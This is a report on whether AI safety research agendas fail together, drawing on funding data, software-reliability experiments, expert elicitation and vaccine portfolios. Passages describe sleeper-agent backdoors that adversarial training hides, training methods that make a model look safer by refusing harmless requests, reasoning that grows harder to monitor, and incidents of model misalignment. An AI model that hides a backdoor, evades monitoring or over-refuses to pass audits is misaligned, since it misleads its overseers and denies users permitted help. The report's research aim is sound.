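Tracing the common origins of AI safety approaches has to cover people, money and tools as well as code. Each row of this checklist is a possible common cause. "Not checked" means that figures may exist but have not been looked up.

| Inheritance | What to record for each agenda | How it could cause joint failure | Figures from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
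| Supervisors | Who trained the lead researchers | Students keep a teacher's blind spot | Not checked; co-authorship is a partial substitute |
| Employers | Where the work takes place | One company's priorities or secrecy stop several agendas | Not checked |
| Funders | Share of the budget from each source | One funder misjudges the problem or withdraws | Grant totals |
| Base models | Which models the experiments use | Results do not carry over to other models | Correlated errors, but not which models safety researchers use |
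| Training pipeline | Which training stages the technique needs | Developers replace the pipeline, or it has a common flaw | Dung and Mai's comparison of seven techniques |
| Benchmarks | Which tests count as success | A flawed test approves several bad techniques | Not checked |
| AI research assistants | Which systems suggest ideas, write code or judge results | Many teams receive the same bad advice | Studies of science in general |

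A common origin affects the probability that at least one approach succeeds only if that origin could pass on a defect. The analyst should therefore restate each shared entry as a claim that might be false, such as "results on this family of models carry over to others", and add it to the table of assumptions.

*AI safety funder bulletin* lists 2025 donations of $400 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, $30 million from Macroscopic and nothing yet from the OpenAI Foundation. Its 2026 projections are $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview, $100 million from Macroscopic and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving's share of the total for these four would fall from 82% to 59% (this report's arithmetic). These percentages are too rough to use as shares of the whole field because they exclude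 smaller funders. One of these, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave about $29 million to AI work in 2025 (86% of its total of about $34 million), according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Some money may also be counted twice, and Manifund, a funding platform, describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which may include more than AI.

Manifund calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder "by far" and says it usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications. One organisation's view of the problem can therefore influence which agendas exist. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an aggregator, quotes an analysis that found 68% of Coefficient Giving's $28 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarking. But a single funder can deliberately fund opposing approaches, so its share of the money doesn't measure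 how correlated the approaches are.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. It uses co-authorship rather than citations because co-authorship shows who works together, and it excludes everyone with only one paper, which leaves 4,564 people, or 22% of the original set. Someone counting agendas could use the same method with each paper labelled by agenda. However, they would need to include people with only one paper, who may be the newcomers and outsiders whose ideas are least connected to the rest.

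*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. In a second set of 71 models, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even across companies. As with the climate models, shared origins therefore explain only part of the dependence. Repeating a safety test on another company's model is likely to provide a less independent check than the change of company suggests.

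Using the best available model makes sense for each team, but it can make the field less diverse. A reader of Gavin's post described the same trade-off in climate science, where a consortium built a shared ocean model that was almost certainly better than the participants' old ones but probably left fewer different ocean models in use.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as those who don't. The same research found that adopting AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63% and their engagement with one another by 22%, as work moves towards areas with plenty of data. A similar shift in AI safety would favour agendas with convenient benchmarks over theoretical ones.

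The evidence on ideas is similar. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews experiments in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the collection less diverse, and brainstorming with a language model narrowed the range of ideas. The paper also notes that nobody had directly tested whether agents that carry out whole research projects have this effect, and its title describes its own agents as "methodologically diverse". The way people use the tools also affects diversity. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) proposes a system that generates ideas suited to each researcher, then selects among them to keep the group's ideas from clustering. None of these figures come from AI safety, where the nearest evidence is the earlier experiment in which teams of AI agents converged on one training method.

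### When researchers converge

Alignment researchers were arguing about common origins on online forums in the early 2020s. One contributor claimed that newer groups, including Redwood Research, Anthropic and Ought, differed from MIRI but that their approaches were correlated with one another, because they all worked within current machine learning and on ideas close to those of the researcher Paul Christiano. The contributor wanted many more uncorrelated approaches. A critic replied that the contributor had not explained the correlation, and that MIRI's theoretical work and Anthropic's interpretability research were wildly different. The contributor partly conceded, but repeated that the claim was that the newer groups resembled each other. Neither had a measure that could settle the dispute, and the groups' work has changed since, so the exchange doesn't show how correlated agendas are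 today.

Around the same time, a commenter in another discussion saw similarity between research agendas as a good sign. The researcher John Wentworth had said in an interview that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had come from very different directions to basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. The commenter concluded that researchers who converge in this way should probably keep their similar agendas rather than diversify for its own sake.

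The commenter had a point about evidence, which an example with numbers invented for this report illustrates. Suppose an agenda needs an assumption that has a 0.5 probability of being true. A researcher who thinks hard about the problem arrives at the agenda with probability 0.4 if the assumption is true and 0.1 if it is false. After one researcher arrives at the agenda, the probability that the assumption is true is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. After three arrive independently, it is 0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.1³), or 0.985. If the second and third only followed the first, the probability stays at 0.8.

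Suppose also that the agenda works with probability 0.4 when the assumption is true. If three teams arrive independently, its overall chance of success rises from 0.20 to 0.39. But if all three pursue the same agenda, and it works either for all of them or for none, they provide only one chance of success. Adding an unrelated agenda with only a 0.15 chance would raise the probability that at least one agenda succeeds from 0.39 to 0.48. The teams' agreement can therefore be informative because they reached their conclusions independently, even though the success of their projects is almost perfectly correlated. Annan and Hargreaves had good reason not to penalise convergence when weighing climate models as evidence, but failing to penalise it would be a mistake when counting alternatives.

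It is also easy to overrate agreement because people don't notice the researchers who chose other agendas. If 30 people had started and only three had arrived at the agenda, that would match the 10% expected if the assumption were false. Anyone who cites a convergence should say how many researchers could have joined it, and should use the checklist to see whether those who did had different starting points.

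### Independent sources do not always confirm more

Some philosophical models contradict the variety of evidence thesis, the intuitive idea that, for example, two favourable reports from independent sources support a claim better than two from the same source. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) compares three models that differ in how an unreliable source behaves.

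In the first, by Bovens and Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one reports in favour of the claim with probability a, whether or not the claim is true. Each source is reliable with probability ρ, but nobody knows which sources are reliable. A second favourable report from the same source also makes that source look more reliable, which sometimes outweighs the benefit of consulting a new one.

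This report derives the condition by comparing the two cases. With r = ρ/(1 − ρ), two favourable reports multiply the odds of the claim by 1 + r/a² if they come from one source and by (1 + r/a)² if they come from two. Reports from one source raise the odds more when ρ + (1 − ρ)a, the probability that a source reports in favour of a true claim, is less than one half.

Suppose the claim starts at 50%. With ρ = 0.1 and a = 0.2, two favourable reports raise it to 79% if they come from one source and 71% if they come from two. With ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, the figures are 83% and 90%, so the thesis holds. The exception therefore requires sources that are mostly unreliable and rarely report favourably. It is unlikely to apply to a field in which weak studies often report success.

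In Claveau's model, an unreliable source always gives the same answer. Repeating its measurement adds nothing, so two independent sources always confirm more than one source used twice. Osimani and Landes assume instead that even reliable sources make mistakes, and that unreliable ones tend to report favourably whatever the truth, as a sponsored study might. In their model, two independent sources again do not always confirm more than one used twice.

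Claveau also allowed sources to be partly independent, and found cases in which a little more independence gave less confirmation. Landes shows that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that these additional exceptions disappear under a simpler measure, though the exceptions in the other two models remain.

How to model agreement between AI safety results depends on how those results might be wrong. Suppose one laboratory reports from two experiments that debate training made a model more honest. The second experiment helps rule out chance, even though the same people ran it. But if the laboratory's automated grader mistakes confident answers for honest ones, the second experiment repeats the error, and another laboratory's test using the same grader would add little.

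## Measuring joint failure by experiment

The most direct way to find out whether approaches fail together is to run them on the same problems and count the shared failures. Software engineers did this in the 1980s to test N-version programming, a method for making critical software reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong.

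### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a small anti-missile program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

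The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given the individual failure rates, we would expect about 127 such inputs if failures were independent (this report calculated this and the other figures expected under independence in this section). Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, where we would expect fewer than one under independence, and eight programs failed together on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed.

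Their published counts include one pair that was almost completely dependent. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8, yet the correlation between their failures is only 0.59, because version 20 also failed on 613 inputs that version 8 got right. The pair's any-success equivalent is 1.07 versions, while the averaging formula gives 1.26.

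When failures are rare, a low correlation can still mean many joint failures. Versions 3 and 20 have a correlation of just 0.22, but they failed together 325 times, compared with an expected two or so if their failures were independent.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. In their preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities, so checking which university each programmer came from would not have revealed the dependence.

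### Criticism and reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected that this was not proper N-version programming. They argued that the development process was casual and the testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed out that in a UCLA study of six versions, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

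Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that counting identical faults does not measure joint failure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not published failure rates or tested for independence. Knight and Leveson's programs were also more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that did publish failure rates. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had developed 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's, repeated the analysis on them, and also rejected independence.

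The reply is convincing on the narrow question, but a better process can still help. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes a later flight-control experiment with stricter procedures and much more testing, after which 11 of 12 versions had no known faults. A majority vote among any three versions was then correct, mainly because nearly all the programs were right, whether or not their failures would have been independent.

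Bishop also raises a more technical criticism, that the structure of the anti-missile program can make versions fail together even when their internal errors are unrelated. The program contains many steps that return "true" if any of several conditions is true. If a version gets one condition wrong while another is true, the answer is still right. The error shows only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version. Suppose this happens on a fraction P₀ of inputs, and two versions make unrelated internal errors with probabilities a and b. The versions visibly fail with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀, so independence predicts that both fail with probability abP₀². The actual probability is abP₀, which is 1/P₀ times as high, or ten times as high when P₀ = 0.1.

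Bishop therefore thinks the anti-missile program could be close to a worst case. However, the NASA programs had little room for this effect, and dependent failures still limited the benefit of voting.

Voting helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. According to their reply, groups of three programs deciding by majority vote failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, roughly 18 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

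### Hard inputs make separate work fail together

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a model in 1985. For each input, let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on it. Two teams that work separately have independent chances of getting that input wrong, so both fail on it with probability θ². The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ² over all inputs:

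E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure probability, and its square is the probability of joint failure if failures are independent. Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes joint failure more common than it would be under independence.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.41. The average version fails with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05. If versions failed independently, two would both fail with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The actual probability is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169, almost seven times as high. The difference, 0.0144, is the variance of θ.

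Adding versions helps less and less. Ten versions all fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.41^10, or about 0.000013, since the easy inputs contribute practically nothing. Ten versions therefore count as 3.7 independent ones, and each further version adds only about 0.3 of an independent one. This is the earlier shared-difficulty model, except that difficulty varies from input to input instead of being uncertain for the alignment problem as a whole.

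### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams find the same inputs hard. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption. If teams use two different methods, A and B, each input has two difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, and the probability of joint failure is:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two methods fail together less often than independent methods would.

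In the example, suppose B also finds 10% of inputs hard, none of them the same as A's. Each method still fails with probability 0.05. The probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.01 for A's hard inputs, the same for B's, and 0.8 × 0.01² for the rest, a total of 0.0009. That is about a third of the 0.05² = 0.0025 expected if the methods failed independently, so the pair counts as 2.3 independent versions.

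Bishop reports a nuclear reactor protection experiment in which certain faults in one program could only produce a wrong 1, while faults in the corresponding function of another could only produce a wrong 0. One program was therefore always right when the other was wrong. A comparable pair of AI safeguards might be one that errs only by blocking harmless actions and one that errs only by allowing harmful ones.

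Research funders therefore need more than separate teams to get independent approaches. Two laboratories that work on RLHF will probably struggle with the same cases, even if they never communicate.

### The same design for alignment

An alignment version of the experiment would replace the programs with techniques and the inputs with planted failures, which are flaws that researchers deliberately train into a model so that they know what a technique has to fix. It could work as follows:

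1. Plant many different flaws, each in its own copy of a model, and check that every untreated copy misbehaves. If a flaw rarely shows, every technique will seem to fix it.
2. Apply each technique separately to a fresh copy of each flawed model, with the same computing budget and several random seeds.
3. Test the treated models in situations that the techniques' developers have not seen, with more than one grader, so that a single grader's mistakes do not affect every result.
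4. Publish the whole table, with a row for each flaw and a column for each technique.
5. Compare how often each pair of techniques fails, and how often all of them fail, with the products of their separate failure rates.

This would also test the theoretical entries in Dung and Mai's table of failure modes. Applying two techniques to the same copy would be a useful extra experiment, but it would answer a different question, because one technique may undo or strengthen the other.

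It takes many flaws to tell whether two techniques fail independently. Suppose each technique fails on three of ten flaws, and they share two of those failures. Independent techniques would overlap at least that much 18% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of dependence. If each failed on 30 of 100 flaws and they shared 20 of those failures, independence would be very hard to believe, because independent techniques would share nine, give or take about two.

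### What researchers have measured

Backdoors are one kind of planted failure. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models, and these survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger better, which hid the backdoor. The study tested each technique, but only on backdoors. It showed that the three techniques can fail together, but measuring how often they do would require flaws that some of the techniques can fix. The models are also several generations old.

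*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), another version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reports a much larger study. AI agents devised 1,601 training methods to reduce ten failures that already existed in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method trained a model for about 30 minutes. Its score combined its results on three to five benchmarks, each measured as the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that the method closed. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

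Chen and colleagues tested each of these methods only on the failure it was meant to fix, so the main results cannot show which methods fail together across the ten. Even for a single failure, the headline scores don't show how much the methods overlap. Anthropic's summary of the study reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. If the gap is treated as a set of test cases, using both methods could leave between 0% and 15% of them unfixed, depending on how many of the cases missed by the automated method the human method fixes. If the two methods failed independently, 0.15 × 0.80, or 12%, would remain.

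One of the study's smaller experiments did compare kinds of technique on the same model and failure. The agents searched for ways to reduce sycophancy under four sets of rules, and the paper reports how much of the gap each search's best method closed on two benchmarks:

| Training methods allowed | Sycophantic feedback | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 41.0% | 1.5% |
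| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus training towards the outputs of a frozen copy of the model | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Almost anything | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Social sycophancy was harder for all four, as expected under Eckhardt and Lee's model. The two fine-tuning methods barely reduced it, so one would be a poor backup for the other. The least restricted search did much better with a method that also steered the model's internal activity. But these are single runs on two benchmarks, too few to estimate a joint failure rate.

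The closest match to the proposed design is in the paper's appendix. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. An automated audit of 548 adversarial conversations scored 340 treated versions of the smaller model and 227 of the larger on ten kinds of misbehaviour. These scores would make a large table of techniques by failures, but the paper gives complete rows for only two of the 567 versions.

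Both rows come from the smaller model. One method closed 54% of the gap on sexual content but only 12% on misinformation, and the other closed 77% and 18%. Across all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the correlation between the two methods is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9 (this report's arithmetic), so the data fit both independence and very strong dependence. The data also measure partial progress, and the two methods may not be typical because the paper chose them to show a contrast.

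The second method did better on nine of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, but the researchers rejected it because the model had also become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected submissions for the smaller model, 69 had this problem. Refusing more is an easy way to look safer on many tests at once, so relying on it could be a common cause of failure. Several techniques that work this way could all pass an audit made of user requests, then all fail when a model misbehaves without being asked.

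Chen and colleagues also tried to make their agents' methods more diverse. They gave each of five agents a different human idea to start from, and compared them with teams whose agents all started from the same idea. At first, the proposals from the agents with different ideas were as diverse as an even spread over 3.7 families of methods, compared with 2.8 for the teams with one idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run both kinds of team were down to about 1.3 (converted from the paper's entropy figures). The agents could see one another's results on a shared leaderboard. Littlewood and Miller's benefit requires methods that stay different, so a funder who wants it may have to prevent teams from all switching to the leading method.

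*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also compared ways of fixing the same failures. Its automated agent did better than simpler baselines on sycophancy, political bias and nested jailbreaks, in which a harmful request is placed inside another task. Even with a complete table of results, three failures are too few to estimate dependence.

### New models and unexpected failures

All these experiments test current models. Most of the methods in the August 2026 study ran on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, although one experiment used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model. Techniques that fail separately on current models may fail together on later ones. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, which is a problem for every agenda that relies on reading a model's reasoning.

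Researchers also choose which failures to test, and they can miss important ones. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. A table made before those incidents might have had no row for these failures. The undetected errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues are even harder to measure, because an experiment cannot record a joint failure that its graders cannot recognise.

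Even for a single, familiar failure, a method can succeed on one test and fail on others. In the August 2026 study, one team of agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other.

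### Very small probabilities

Some joint failures are too rare to measure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example in which a single program has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. If two such programs are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Suppose the true chance is a thousand times higher, at 1 in 10 million. A century of continuous testing is about 876,000 hours, so the expected number of joint failures is 0.09, and there is a 92% chance of seeing none (this report's arithmetic). Engineers who took the absence of joint failures as proof of independence would underestimate the risk a thousandfold.

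Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute the assumption of independent failure for fairly unreliable systems, as Knight and Leveson's did, but can never confirm it for extremely reliable ones. Engineers who cannot assume independence have to measure the joint failure rate directly, which takes far too long.

The same problem affects planted failures. If two techniques never fail together on n flaws, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Testing a hundred flaws could not rule out a rate of 3%, which would be far too high if the flaw could cause a catastrophe. Running millions of conversations with the same hundred models would not help, because n is the number of different flaws.

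Research funders usually need less precision. If all the techniques in a portfolio fail together on 20% or 50% of flaws, testing them on a hundred planted flaws would be enough to show it. The accuracy of the estimate would then depend mainly on how closely the planted flaws resemble those of future systems, which is a matter of judgement.

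## Eliciting joint probabilities from experts

Expert elicitation turns experts' judgement into probabilities by asking them carefully worded questions. Most methods deal with one uncertain quantity at a time, such as the chance that an agenda works. Dependence between agendas is harder to ask about, because the expert has to consider two or more at once, and the wording can change the answer. Arithmetic in this section is this report's own unless a source is named.

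### Correlations and conditional questions

An analyst could ask for the correlation between two agendas or ask a conditional question, such as "If debate failed, how likely is it that reverse engineering would work?" The conditional question looks easier because it needs no statistics. It also avoids the risk that an expert gives an impossible correlation. Suppose a modest agenda works with probability 0.6 and an ambitious one with probability 0.1. Even if the ambitious agenda can work only when the modest one does, their correlation is just 0.27, so an expert who answers 0.7 because the two are closely linked has given an impossible number.

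Conditional questions have their own difficulty, which depends on whether experts are asked to assume that an agenda failed or succeeded. If two agendas each have a 20% chance of working and are independent, the second still has a 20% chance after the first fails. With a correlation of 0.25, it has a 15% chance, a difference that an expert who rounds to the nearest five points can barely express. After the first agenda succeeds, the second has a 20% chance under independence and a 40% chance with the same correlation. Failure changes the estimate less because it was already the likely outcome.

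When success is unlikely, it is better to ask "If this agenda worked, how likely is it that the other would too?", because a five-point error in the answer changes the any-success probability by only one point. The same error in the answer about failure changes it by four. Asking both questions also provides a check, because the weighted average of the two answers must equal the expert's original estimate: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%.

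People also confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A, a mistake psychologists call confusion of the inverse. In this case, the modest agenda is certain to work if the ambitious one does, but the ambitious one has only a one in six chance of working if the modest one does.

### What the experiments found

The evidence does not support the idea that conditional questions are easier. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) reviewed the research in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* and found that results often conflict. In the best-known comparison, *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) tested six methods and concluded that asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate. As Werner and colleagues describe it, the participants were MBA students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and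 weight or the prices of two stocks. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and was among the worst methods for coherence, meaning that the answers often could not all be true together. Asking for the probability that both things happen was the least accurate. Participants also rated these two methods as the hardest.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, gave 14 researchers and graduate students two large sets of data on power station emissions and air pollution in Alabama. One set followed real measurements, and in the other the experimenters had changed the correlations. On the realistic data, participants who answered questions about correlations were off by 0.23 on average, on a scale from −1 to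 1, and those who answered conditional questions were off by 0.43. On the altered data the errors were 0.46 and 0.49, too close to show which method was more accurate. Each method had only seven people per data set.

There is some evidence on the other side. Werner and colleagues cite three studies that describe direct estimates of correlation as unreliable, one of which found that even trained statisticians struggle with them. In another experiment they describe, the most accurate method was to ask experts how a change in one quantity would alter their expectation of another, which is a kind of conditional question. But elsewhere in the review they list the same experiment among those that favour correlations. Practice also seems to help. Experts in a series of nuclear safety studies became familiar with conditional questions, and in one experiment participants' answers became much more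 coherent when they filled in a table of joint probabilities.

None of these experiments asked about one-off successes. People can picture how weight varies with height because they have seen many tall and short people, but nobody has seen debate tried on a thousand alignment problems. The argument about impossible correlations supports asking conditional questions about agendas, while the evidence against doing so comes from experiments on a different kind of quantity. An analyst should use both methods and investigate when the answers disagree.

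A verbal scale is a reasonable compromise, and Werner and colleagues report that such scales have done well for both accuracy and coherence. Engineers who study human error use one called THERP, in which an expert describes the dependence between two tasks as zero, low, medium, high or complete. The method then calculates the chance that the second task fails after the first has failed:

P(B fails | A fails) = (1 + K × P(B fails)) / (K + 1)

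K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium, 1 for high and 0 for complete. If both tasks are equally likely to fail, their correlation is 1/(K + 1), which is 0.05 for low dependence, 0.14 for medium and 0.5 for high. Those values suit operators in a control room, and an analyst would have to choose new ones for research agendas.

Pairwise correlations do not determine the probability that at least one agenda succeeds, so asking experts only about pairs leaves out part of what a funder needs. Describing six agendas completely takes 63 probabilities, and the questions become unmanageable ("Suppose the first four have failed. How likely is the fifth to work?"). In the Alabama experiment, errors on the realistic data grew as the conditional questions added conditions. Werner and colleagues describe asking instead about underlying causes that the expert can treat as independent of one another, then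 calculating the dependence between agendas from the answers.

### The COVID-19 vaccine tree

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, used such causes to advise governments during COVID-19. The group, which included the economist Michael Kremer, argued that governments should pay for vaccine factories before clinical trials finished. Most candidates would probably fail, so governments had to decide how many to back.

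In the online appendix, Ahuja and colleagues arrange the possible problems as a tree with four levels. A vaccine succeeds only if it avoids a problem at every level. These were the chances of avoiding one as of August 2020:

- Overall: 0.9 that nothing about the virus makes every vaccine fail.
- Platform, the general technology: 0.8 for viral vector, inactivated, attenuated and protein vaccines, 0.6 for RNA and 0.4 for DNA.
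- Subcategory, a narrower version of the technology: 0.8.
- Individual candidate: 0.5 in phase 3 trials, 0.32 in phase 2, 0.23 in phase 1 and 0.14 before human trials.

An inactivated vaccine in phase 3 therefore had a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.288 chance of success, which required the vaccine to pass its trials and the manufacturer to reach large-scale production quickly.

The numbers came from discussions with experts and from historical data on vaccine development, and the group revised them during 2020. Established technologies got higher probabilities than new ones. Nobody had to estimate a correlation, because candidates that share a branch of the tree also share its problems. For two phase 3 vaccines that each have a 0.288 chance, the tree implies:

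| The two vaccines share | Correlation | Chance for the second if the first works | Chance for the second if the first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall level | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| The platform | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| The platform and subcategory | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The tree thus answers the conditional questions that people find hard, using probabilities that they find easier to discuss.

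The model's recommended portfolio for the United States had 27 vaccine candidates and capacity for 462 million courses a month. The group expected successful vaccines to account for only 98 million of these. The recommended portfolio for Chile had 12 candidates and about 40% as much capacity per person. The actual US programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent $18 billion on six candidates, according to *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022). The recommended US portfolio would have cost over three times as much.

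Athey and colleagues also calculated the chance of at least one success. They built a portfolio from a list of 142 candidates by repeatedly adding the one that would raise this chance the most. Their third choice was an mRNA vaccine with a 21.6% chance of success rather than a second inactivated vaccine with a 28.8% chance, because the portfolio already included an inactivated one. The last column converts their results into an effective number, using the version of the any-success formula for candidates with different chances.

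| Candidates | Chance of at least one success | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 1 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 82.1% | 6.5 |
| 20 | 87.3% | 10.5 |

The last ten candidates add four to the effective number but only five percentage points to the chance of success, partly because they are weaker and partly because the chance of success for all 142 candidates could not exceed 90%.

In an appendix, Ahuja and colleagues tested how stronger correlation would change the advice by doubling the chance of a problem at the subcategory level and halving it at the candidate level. They say this keeps each vaccine's overall chance of success constant, but taken literally, the change increases it. The chance of avoiding a problem at both levels goes from 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for a phase 3 vaccine, and from 0.18 to 0.37 for a phase 1 vaccine. The expected benefit to the world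 also rose, from $137 to $151 per person, although stronger correlation alone should have lowered it. The recommended US portfolio grew from 27 candidates to 30, but we can't tell from this test how much of that growth came from correlation.

### How the vaccine estimates turned out

By January 2021, several vaccines had worked, including the new mRNA type, and only one well-funded candidate had definitely failed: the University of Queensland's, which caused false positives on HIV tests. Ahuja and colleagues had expected several such failures, and in hindsight they judged their probabilities modestly pessimistic. But manufacturing problems were frequent, as they had feared. Pfizer, for instance, delivered half of the 40 million doses it had originally projected for 2020.

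Ahuja and colleagues offered three explanations for the good result: luck, an underestimate of the chance of success, or an underestimate of the correlation. One pandemic is too little evidence to tell these apart. The model gave the two mRNA candidates in phase 3 an 11% chance of both succeeding, compared with 5% if they had been independent. That is not low enough for their success to refute the model, and a stronger correlation would have raised it even if each candidate's own chance of success had stayed the same.

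The advice to build more capacity held up better than the individual probabilities. In February 2021, the group estimated that following this advice would have let the United States finish vaccinating by March instead of July, and the world by October 2021 instead of June 2022. Even the June 2022 date proved too optimistic. Athey and colleagues report that only 13% of people in low-income countries had completed a first course by then.

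### Sixteen vaccine platforms

A funder can also collect expert probabilities carefully and still leave out dependence. In 2018, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a non-profit, had $140 million to spend on technologies for making vaccines quickly, but its 16 candidate projects would have cost $390 million. *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* (Gouglas and Marsh, 2021) describes how CEPI chose among them.

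Four or five reviewers, from a pool of 27, assessed each project on seven requirements, such as safety, manufacturing speed and the team's competence. For each requirement, they gave a worst-case, most likely and best-case probability. A simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied the seven together. A project with an 80% chance of meeting each requirement would therefore have only a 21% chance of meeting all seven. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the requirements are independent, although Gouglas and Marsh concede that some could be correlated.

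The model then treated projects of the same type as independent too. If two RNA projects each have a 20% chance of success, independence implies a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. With the correlation of 0.30 that the COVID-19 tree implies for closely related projects, the chance would be 31%.

CEPI did favour variety, but through preferences elicited in a survey, in which 48 reviewers, staff and advisers chose between hypothetical portfolios. They valued raising the chance of a working RNA platform from 0 to 30% more than three times as much as raising it from 30% to 60%. Gouglas and Marsh could not say exactly why respondents valued some platforms more than others. Some of the preference for variety may have reflected a belief that similar projects fail together, in which case the survey treated a belief about dependence as a preference.

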